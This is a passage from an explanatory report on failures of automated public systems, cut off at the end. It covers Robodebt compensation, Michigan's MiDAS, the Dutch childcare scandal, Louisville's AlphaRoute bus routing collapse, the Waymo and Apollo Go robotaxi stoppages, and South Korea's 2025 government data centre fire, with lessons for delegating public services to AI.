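Repayment was fairly quick. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and began paying them on 27 July. By the time it settled the class action that November, it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of the money due. It could move this fast because it cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, without recalculating them, even though some people may really have been overpaid. All the debts came from the same formula, so officials had a clear test for whom to repay. They might not have had one if a language model had made the errors.

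Under the first settlement, the government also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. The court approved the settlement in June 2021, and people received their shares in 2022. Each share depended on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it, so the shares could again be calculated largely by formula.

Compensation for distress, illness and lost opportunities has taken much longer. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. Its documents gave victims grounds to challenge the first settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The court approved this on 23 June 2026. Beach sets out two ways to claim:

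- **A fixed payment** is A$1,750 for most people from whom the government collected an unlawful debt. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them.
- **An individual assessment** can bring more, but the person has to give details and evidence of the losses. Compensation for a psychiatric illness has a limit of A$50,000.

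Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026. Individual payments should start in mid-2028. The court had heard an estimate that they would all be complete by the end of July 2028, which now leaves little room for delay.

About 116,000 people registered, from a group of up to 471,000 according to SBS News. The first settlement had not required registration. One objector told the court that many members of this group were vulnerable and unlikely to understand that they had to register. Robodebt had also relied on people receiving a notice, understanding it and replying in time. Another objector said that people in financial hardship often had no records to prove their illness because they had been unable to seek medical help. It is hard to avoid asking for evidence when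 losses vary so much, but most people who paid a debt can at least get the fixed payment without providing any.

Australia has proposed a different remedy for income apportionment, an older practice that spread earnings across two or more fortnights if it was unclear when a person had earned them. Centrelink used it from 1991 to 2020, and the Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023. It may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by around three million people. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to make the past calculations lawful and offer payments to those affected. The minister argued that reopening the debts would cause distress and take staff away from other services. According to Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, the offer was A$600 a person. The scheme would avoid an enormous recalculation, but people who had lost more than A$600 could not lawfully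 claim the rest.

### Changes since the Royal Commission

The Commission recommended that agencies tell the public when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

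Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which can cancel the benefits of people who do not complete required job-search activities, also shows why such audits matter. In April 2022 the law changed to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. SBS News reports that the Ombudsman found the system had still automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people. After the head of the department ordered a pause, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments. An outside review found that the department could not properly trace the system's automatic rules back to the law. Stopping time runs until the last automated decision takes effect, which can be well after the order to stop.

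### Why the published figures differ

The court's figure of 433,000 covers people with at least one debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The first class action was larger, with about 648,000 members, because it also included people whose debts Centrelink worked out from their own payslips or bank statements after they received a Robodebt letter. Murphy found that about 202,000 members had no averaged debt left to refund or compensate.

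News reports often round the number affected to between 440,000 and 450,000. The government has also referred to more than 500,000 victims, as Albanese did in 2023 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. SBS News reports 526,000 recipients and about 794,000 debts, but gives the same A$1.76 billion total that the court attributes to 433,000 people. These larger counts probably include some debts that did not rely on averaging. The court's figure is the safest for unlawful debts because the government accepted it in legal proceedings.

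The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. More than A$1 billion of that is demands the government cancelled before anyone paid them. The money returned or promised to people is about A$1.3 billion: A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million from the first settlement and A$475 million from the second, before some legal and funding costs.

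Sources also differ on when Robodebt started. A pilot began in early 2015, the courts count from July 2015, and the BBC uses 2016, when the online system launched.

### Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Michigan's unemployment agency made some of the same choices with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period and treat a mismatch with the weekly reports as a sign of fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefit.

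The agency stopped these fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed about 40,000 of them and found 85% wrong. In about 22,600 other cases, where staff were at least partly involved, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups could also have contained different kinds of cases. Australia has no comparable error rate, because it cancelled the averaged debts without reviewing each one. Michigan refunded about US$21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another US$20 million to settle a class action. A court approved the settlement in 2024.

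In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits from about 2005 to 2019. Officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit for a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013, a model trained on past cases helped select which claims they examined, using nationality as one factor. That model makes the Dutch case closer to modern AI than Robodebt or MiDAS, although the harshest part, the demand for full repayment, came from how officials and courts applied the law.

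The Dutch government first estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 had asked for a review by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials recognised more than half of them as victims. That share covers only people who came forward, so it is not an error rate for all the authority's decisions. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Officials were still assessing claims for further losses in 2025, six years after the wrongful recoveries ended.

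## The 2023 failure of computer-planned school buses in Louisville

On 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year, school buses in Louisville, Kentucky, ran so late that some children got home near 10 p.m. Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers the city, had just switched to routes planned with help from the company AlphaRoute. The district closed its schools for more than a week to repair the routes. The bad plan led to a stoppage within a day, whereas Robodebt ran for years before a court case ended it. The most detailed account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned and released in March 2024.

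### Too few drivers, more journeys

The district had about 96,000 students and a shortage of drivers. It ended the previous school year with 731 bus routes, each made up of several runs. By November 2022, staff privately expected to have only about 550 drivers in August 2023.

The district's new school choice plan let children in West Louisville attend a school near home or one farther away, and students already enrolled elsewhere could stay where they were. Staff estimated that the plan would require 100 to 125 more routes, but apparently never told the school board. To manage with fewer drivers, the district replaced its two main start times with three (7:40, 8:40 and 9:40), so that one bus could serve three schools in a morning. The new school choices, start times and routes all took effect on the same day.

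### How the optimiser used up the slack

A routing optimiser looks for routes that need the fewest buses or the least driving, within limits such as how long a child may ride, how many children fit on a bus and when the bus must reach school. Some of these limits are estimates.

AlphaRoute used a spreadsheet to ask the district for its limits. A district employee answered several questions with a question mark, and AlphaRoute then recorded tighter values.

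| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's value |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, already extended because of the shortage | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw students from across the district. All four changes made it easier to plan with fewer buses and harder for drivers to keep to the timetable. AlphaRoute also lowered the number of older students per bus, which tended to increase the number of buses needed.

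In an invented example, one driver serves schools that start at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, and unloading takes 5 minutes. The tight plan has 55-minute runs with no pause between them, and the bus is due 5 minutes before each bell. The looser plan has 45-minute runs with a 10-minute pause after each, and the bus is due 15 minutes before each bell. In both plans, every run has 20 stops, and each stop takes 60 seconds instead of the planned 30, so each run takes 10 minutes longer than planned.

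| School starts | Tight plan: due | Tight plan: arrives | Looser plan: due | Looser plan: arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:45 | 7:25 | 7:35 |
| 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:55 | 8:25 | 8:35 |
| 9:40 | 9:35 | 10:05 | 9:25 | 9:35 |

Under the tight plan, the bus is 5 minutes late for the first school, 15 for the second and 25 for the third, because the driver starts each run with the delay from the last one. Under the looser plan, the pause absorbs the delay and every child arrives before the bell. But drivers can collect fewer children on a shorter run, so the looser plan needs more buses and drivers.

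Before the change, Louisville's drivers were used to two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. By January 2024, 382 of the 554 morning buses had at least three runs, and 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had at least four.

### The first day and the return to school

Some children waited for buses that never came. A school cafeteria worker told WDRB, a local television station, that children were still arriving at her school by bus at 2:19 p.m. GPS records show that 45% of buses were late to schools that started at 7:40 a.m., compared with 82% at schools that started at 9:40. These percentages are approximate because some arrivals are missing and others may be false readings. Delays that grew during the morning would produce this increase, but nearly half the buses were late for the first bell, so many routes must have been too long, or too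 unfamiliar to their drivers, from the beginning.

In the afternoon, 16% of the recorded buses arrived at school more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Louisville Public Media (2023) describes a mother whose five-year-old had not come home by 7 p.m. The district's help line closed at 7 and the depots' lines were busy, so she called the police, who asked for her daughter's hair and eye colour. The district had assigned only the usual number of staff to the help line, even though principals and bus coordinators had reported problems with the routes since July.

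The superintendent, Marty Pollio, cancelled classes for the next two days and later extended the closure. Blad (2023), in *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*, reports six cancelled days. Staff shortened some routes, and drivers practised them. More than 200 other employees volunteered to help on the buses, some by reading out GPS directions, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). The district used vehicles from its early childhood programmes to carry students whose buses were late, and postponed those programmes by at least two weeks.

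Elementary and middle schools reopened on 18 August, and high schools on 21 August. On the first day back, the last child got off the bus at 7:43 p.m., which Newsday reports was similar to the first day of the previous year. Bus service therefore resumed after 8 days for younger children and 11 for older ones, but reliable service took much longer. In a December survey by Prismatic, 66% of principals called transport "much worse" than the year before.

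In April 2024 the board approved cuts to buses for magnet students. A driver later told WDRB that drivers had "basically" designed their own routes and that the year had gone far better. The drivers' knowledge may have helped, but the cuts make it hard to tell how much.

### What the audit blamed, and the replies

Prismatic's team held 101 interviews, visited 32 schools, received 109 survey responses from principals and examined routing and GPS data. Few staff had kept written notes of meetings, and an unusual number feared retaliation for talking to the auditors.

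The audit found that AlphaRoute's routes were late and incomplete. They left out most stops for two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools. Some children would have had to cross large roads without a crosswalk. Prismatic estimated that up to 90% of runs differed between morning and afternoon, so learning the morning run did little to help drivers in the afternoon. Drivers' route sheets grew from about 12 pages to more than 30.

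Prismatic also blamed the district's leaders, who had left the transport department out of the planning even though its director asked to join. As with Robodebt, there were warnings before the harm began. The department's coordinators found the problems in mid-July and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. Principals also warned their superiors. When one school's team pointed out that buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, leaders essentially told them to wait and see what happened on the first day. Days before school opened, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

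AlphaRoute and Prismatic disagree about the roughly 5,000 stops that district staff added to the July plan. AlphaRoute said that these stops had disrupted the timetable, and Pollio admitted that staff had not allowed enough extra time for added stops. Prismatic found that staff had needed many of them to correct AlphaRoute's omissions. Its estimates for the different corrections add up to 5,018, which is surprisingly close to the disputed total for rough estimates. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could provide a breakdown to check them against. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media that the company had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 students were missing a stop.

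Prismatic and Hanlon also disagree about when the plan was final. The district had expected most routes in March. Prismatic says the final version arrived on about 17 July, 23 days before school started. Hanlon says AlphaRoute delivered an intended final plan in May, and the district then asked for a new one using different student data. Emails show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June and that the new plans were ready on 7 July. This supports Hanlon's claim that the district contributed to the delay, though his date of 7 July would have given staff only ten more days. An AlphaRoute representative also told Prismatic that the plan delivered on 17 July was meant to be only "about 80% complete", which is hard to reconcile with Hanlon's description of complete routes.

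Hanlon accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it also advises districts on bus routes and start times. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that her company sells neither algorithms nor routing software and had disclosed its routing work for another district in its bid. The concern is still reasonable because several board members wanted to hire Prismatic to help with the next year's routes, but it casts more doubt on Prismatic's judgements about route design than on the GPS records. Prismatic later argued that the district would hardly have cut magnet buses if AlphaRoute's work had played no part in the failure (quoted in Clark, 2024). This argument is weak because a driver shortage could have led to the same cuts.

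The district accepted 16 of 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, but disputed Prieto's statement to the board that it was only 17 drivers short and could improve the routes without cutting service. Rob Fulk, the district's new operations chief, called the driver figure "patently false" and said staff had already trimmed about as much as they could. If Prieto was right, better planning might have saved the magnet buses.

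### Whether AlphaRoute used AI

AlphaRoute had promoted its machine-learning technology to school districts, and WDRB said the company's program used AI. After the failure, the company denied this in a statement to the contrary, quoted by WHAS11, another local station, that AI "has not once been a part of our work with JCPS". The district's spokesman, Mark Hebert, passed on the same assurance in Government Technology's *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools* (2023).

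The company had an obvious reason for its denial, but the audit is consistent with it. The audit describes algorithms and mathematical modelling, and the faults it lists could all come from missing data or badly chosen limits. The company therefore most likely planned the routes using conventional optimisation without machine learning. This method would still count as AI under a broad definition that includes goal-driven optimisation, as the OECD's list of tasks does.

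An AI agent told to use as few buses as possible could produce a timetable with just as little slack if it relied on the same estimates. But the Louisville failure doesn't show how often a language model would leave out a school, or how easily staff would notice.

Aaron Schecter, who studies people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, thought people had trusted AI as "a magic fix", though he had not evaluated AlphaRoute's technology. His explanation may fit the leaders who chose the company, but many principals and coordinators distrusted the routes as soon as they saw them.

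### The warning from Ohio

Two districts in neighbouring Ohio had already had trouble with AlphaRoute. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that Columbus began using the company's routes in autumn 2022. Staff could not adjust them quickly with AlphaRoute's software, and the district returned to its previous program partway through the year. Cincinnati hired AlphaRoute in April 2022, was dissatisfied with the results and had to change routes and inspect every stop in person.

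Louisville signed its first contract with AlphaRoute in June 2021, too early for a reference check to reveal either problem. A check then could still have shown that Boston, where the company's founders had developed their methods, had made only limited use of the routing software. By the time Louisville made a further agreement with AlphaRoute in November 2022 and expanded it in March 2023, Columbus had changed its routes and gone back to its old software. Prismatic found no evidence that the district had checked the company's references.

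Pollio said that the district had spoken to Columbus. He told Louisville Public Media (2023) that Columbus's main problem was implementation and how its computer system communicated with AlphaRoute's. An informal conversation might have left no record for the auditors to find. It could also have made the trouble sound like a technical fault specific to Columbus. Louisville also had difficulty changing routes quickly. Its coordinators had one training session on the software in early July, then added missing stops largely by hand, sometimes using Google Maps or Waze to estimate the extra driving time.

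### What a trial run could have shown

In March 2022, staff told the Louisville school board that a few schools would move to later start times that August as a first phase. Within months the district dropped this phase and decided to introduce all the changes together in August 2023.

Staff could have run some checks without using any buses. They could have compared the list of enrolled students with the list of stops to see which students were missing from the stop list, and recalculated the timetable with 60 seconds per stop to see which buses would be late for their second and third schools.

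Test drives on a sample of routes would have exposed other faults. Some directions required drivers to turn around in the middle of a street, and the route sheets left out directions from the depot to the first stop. Staff could have timed boarding and traffic delays outside schools during the previous school year, since summer test drives in empty buses would not have measured either.

A phased start with a few schools would have tested the new routes with real passengers while most children still travelled on the old routes. But it would have shown less about the whole network, because AlphaRoute's plan saved drivers by sharing buses among many schools. Keeping some buses separate for a trial might also have required more drivers than the district had.

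Any trial would have had to finish while the district could still change its plans. By mid-July, the district had little time to redesign the routes and far too few drivers for the previous year's 731 routes. It has since been more cautious with a new routing program, Traversa. WDRB reports that the district first used Traversa for summer school and plans to introduce it fully in the 2026–27 school year.

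## Robotaxis that stopped in the road in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis are taxis with no human driver. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, many stopped at dark traffic signals in San Francisco and delayed firefighters and an ambulance. On 31 March 2026, about 100 stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China. Unlike Robodebt and the Louisville bus plan, both events clearly involved modern AI.

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates the San Francisco fleet, and the Chinese internet company Baidu operates Wuhan's under the name Apollo Go. The state regulates robotaxis in California, so San Francisco could not set conditions for them. Neither city had delegated any of its work to these companies, but both cities' ambulances and buses needed the same streets. The two cases are good evidence of how a large fleet can fail all at once, but weaker evidence of how quickly a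 city could stop its own fleet, because San Francisco's mayor had to ask Waymo's chief executive by telephone.

### From a substation fire to a blocked ambulance

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number, answers took longer, and cars stood waiting at junctions.

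The city's account is in SFMTA's filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on fire service and emergency call centre records. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | First signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
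| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters are sent to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During the Grant Avenue fire, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then called Waymo's chief executive. He later said the company complied with his request to clear the cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*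 (2025).

The hotline had failed before the blackout, which Waymo called a "novel challenge", although the blackout's scale was new. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true total was probably higher because staff were too busy to record everything. In seven of the incidents, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The harm the cars did is hard to separate from the effects of the blackout. The emergency call centre received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

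### What the published numbers count

In its filing, Waymo reports 829 cars in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

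In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. Waymo's spokesman said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that the company's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, but the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, since some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even an accurate average would be a poor measure of the harm, which depended on where a car stopped and for how long. A ten-minute stop in a quiet side street is a nuisance, but the car that stopped in front of the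 ambulance delayed a patient by 40 minutes.

### Why remote help failed when many cars needed it

In Waymo's system, which it calls remote assistance, a remote worker answers a query from the car or suggests what to do, and the car still drives itself. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 of these workers, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo's fleet has about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per worker.

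Such a small team can be enough because cars normally need help at different times and for different reasons, such as a badly marked building site or a fallen branch. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem within the same hour. The blackout led to a common-cause failure because all the cars relied on working signals and on the same team for help.

In a hypothetical example, 600 cars share ten remote workers. Each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per two hours of driving. That is five a minute across the fleet, and hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout, each car sends one request per ten minutes of driving, which is 60 a minute at first. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are stopped in the road. The other 200 then send 20 requests a minute, which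 the team can just keep up with, but each car that needs help waits 20 minutes.

Doubling the team would still leave 200 cars stopped. If the cars requested help only once in every 30 minutes of driving, the original ten workers could just keep up. Reducing requests may therefore be more effective than hiring more people, provided that the cars can cross safely without help.

The blackout also overloaded the hotline and created more work for the crews who retrieve cars. A dispatcher who could not get through had no quick way to have a car moved. Firefighters can try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to Waymo through the car's external speaker. If a remote worker can't move it either, Waymo can release the controls to the firefighters, but each of these steps takes them away from the emergency.

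Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, later explained that the company had not paused at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo also found that power returned later than the electricity company had estimated.

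Cooper gave a good reason for finishing trips that had already begun, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new passengers until nearly 6 p.m., even though it had been recalling cars for other reasons since about 3 p.m. Suspending rides did not clear the streets immediately, and reports peaked in the two hours afterward.

A change in the law could overload a public office in the same way if it suddenly made thousands of cases too unusual for the office's AI agents to handle. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, though, a waiting permit application does not block an ambulance.

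### What Waymo changed and what it declined to disclose

Waymo's systems can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals spike. The company also says it has trained its hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritise the most urgent problems. Its representatives apologised at a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026. Cooper told the supervisors that the company would keep a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

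The alert addresses late detection and the regional marking addresses the number of questions, both of which Waymo itself identified as causes. Outsiders have no independent results showing how well these measures would work in another blackout. An earthquake could also damage roads and mobile networks, and knowing which traffic signals are out would not solve those problems.

Waymo's representatives would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have enough staff to respond faster. According to SFCTA, they also would not give the ratio of remote workers to cars in operation. The figures of 70 workers and 3,000 cars came out at the same hearing, but they do not show how many people were on duty on 20 December, or how many cars they were helping. Cooper could not say how many extra staff the company had hired. The city's emergency and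 fire departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, but Cooper would not commit to it.

Waymo had been more secretive in January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the company's refusal to publicly give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline. Three weeks later, Waymo released the main figures but still claimed that such data are confidential. The city wants the location and duration of each stop so its planners can tell whether cars tend to block the same fire station or bus route.

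California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that from 1 July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. That should prevent another 53-minute call, but it does not guarantee that the person who answers can move the car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, wants regulators to go further and control how companies use remote assistance.

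### Wuhan: a "system failure" without a published cause

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The next day, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that passengers had got out safely, nobody was injured and the cause was still under investigation. In a video cited by The Standard, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped.

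Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, and somebody answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told him he could leave. Another said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

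Press reports give a more specific cause than the police did. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, states that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the remote computers that support them, but it names no source. This explanation fits what customer service told the passenger, though a call-centre worker's remark is weaker evidence than an engineering finding. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so a complete loss of the cloud might have stopped many more than actually stopped. Perhaps only part of the platform failed, or most of the cars were off duty.

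On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The reported loss of the cloud connection is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan on 1 April. China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that they were in force again. On 3 August, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (ifeng, 2026) reported that people could order an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts. Users in the economic development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian district ordered a car and waited a long time without getting one. The service had not returned to the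 busy city centre.

On 18 August Apollo Go updated its risk notice to passengers. The notice lists network faults, lost communication and power failures among the known risks, and treats ordering a ride as accepting them, though drivers stuck behind a stopped car have not accepted them. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, which legislators first considered a week later, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while a car drives itself.

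### When stopping is the safe action

Engineers often program a self-driving car to stop if it cannot continue safely, which in China is called a minimum-risk strategy. Stopping is usually a sensible default for a single car on an ordinary street, because a stationary car will not run anybody over, other drivers can go round it, and a remote worker has time to look at the problem.

*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports a view from Chinese media that a stop that is safe for one car can become a hazard to the whole city's traffic when dozens of cars do it at once. The cars in Wuhan stopped on ring roads and elevated roads, where drivers behind them did not expect a stationary vehicle. ifeng reports several rear-end collisions, which does not contradict the police statement that nobody was injured.

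Whether a car should stop also depends on what has failed. If its cameras no longer work, driving on may be more dangerous than blocking a lane. If it has only lost contact with the cloud, it may still be able to reach the next exit or a parking bay using its own sensors. For that, it needs enough onboard computing power and map data, and a way to tell which of the two faults it has. The designer also has to accept some risk from a car that drives on after a fault to keep the road clear.

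### A day to resume in one city, four months in the other

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside shock: a power cut | Reported internal fault: lost cloud connection, unconfirmed |
| Scale | 1,593 stops among up to 829 cars | About 100 cars |
| Service suspended | About 55 minutes after requests surged | By the next day |
| Time to clear the streets | Several hours; exact time not disclosed | Some passengers stuck for nearly two hours; full clearance time not published |
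| Restoration time | Less than a day, except where power was still out | About four months, and then only in some districts |

Stoppages are usually detected quickly, and they were in both cities. In San Francisco, though, the time of detection depended on the observer. Firefighters encountered the first car blocking the road at 2:20 p.m. and dispatchers were calling Waymo from about 3 p.m., but Waymo dates the serious trouble to 5 p.m.

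Baidu's restoration took much longer than Waymo's, but the four months include investigation, changes to the system and official permission as well as any repair, and nobody has published how long each took. Baidu may have reconnected its cars within hours. Waymo could point to a cause outside its cars, and that cause mostly went away when the power returned. In Wuhan the suspected fault was in the service itself, so officials had reason to demand changes before letting the cars back.

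A long suspension is easier to tolerate when people have other ways to travel. Wuhan's passengers could use other taxis or public transport while most of Baidu's cars sat under covers in car parks. A city that had replaced its night buses with driverless vehicles would be under much more pressure to restart them before anyone had found the cause of the failure.

### China's standard for automated driving

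China was already preparing a national safety standard when the cars stopped in Wuhan. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February 2026, and the version sent for approval was complete on 16 June. According to ifeng, this version required a car to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with a reasonable strategy that runs on its own local system, rather than leave the problem to a remote worker.

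Regulators approved the final standard on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721—2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is mandatory and covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. According to the ministry's announcement, reprinted in Inner Mongolia News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and the standard sets out when a minimum-risk strategy must begin and how the car must carry it out. The announcement does not mention lost communication, so the clause that ifeng described may have changed before approval.

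One of Baidu's Apollo companies helped draft China's mandatory standard for autonomous driving, alongside carmakers and testing institutions, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Baidu's engineers know how such systems fail, but the company also has an interest in requirements that its existing cars can meet. The standard provides some outside control because independent laboratories will check driving systems in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads.

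Those tests could show whether one car reaches a safe place after losing its connection, but the ministry's list does not include a failure across a whole fleet, when a hundred cars might all choose the same lay-by. San Francisco has asked California's regulators for something closer to a fleet-wide test. It wants companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, discuss them with local agencies and practise them together, on the road where necessary.

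## The 2025 fire that stopped 709 South Korean government systems

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire and the shutdown that followed stopped 709 government systems, and restoring all of them took 95 days. No AI failure was involved, but the case matters for delegation to AI because an agent that issued permits or paid benefits would need the same servers, population registers and identity checks. It is much better documented than the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, since South Korean police, auditors and a government committee investigated it.

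### How one battery stopped a building full of systems

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers for ministries and local governments at three sites. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) puts the total at about 1,600 systems, more than a third of them in Daejeon. They included the 119 emergency call system, online postal services and Government24, the portal where people order certificates.

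NIRS kept lithium batteries in its server rooms to keep the computers running during a power cut. After a battery fire at a private data centre cut off Kakao's and Naver's popular online services in 2022, NIRS decided to move its batteries to the basement to prevent a fire. Workers were moving them when a spark started the 2025 fire at about 8:15 p.m.

The official timeline is in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee. Power to the burning room, 7-1 on the fifth floor, went off at 11:02 p.m. on 26 September. Between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, the centre shut down every other system in the building. Firefighters put the fire out completely at 6 p.m. on 27 September. Engineers had to get cooling and network equipment working on the lower floors before they could switch the computers there back on. They began restoring systems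 at 8 p.m. on 28 September, two days after the fire started.

The fire destroyed 96 systems. The centre shut down another 551, almost six times as many, to protect them from heat. This was probably the right decision, because an intact server is far quicker to restore than a burnt one. But it was necessary only because hundreds of unrelated services shared one building and its cooling.

Those two figures add up to 647, the total the government gave before raising it to 709 on 9 October. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* explains that officials could not count accurately until the centre's internal management system, N-TOPS, which had also gone down, was restored. The people in charge of the recovery therefore had no complete list of the affected systems for almost two weeks.

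### Ninety-five days

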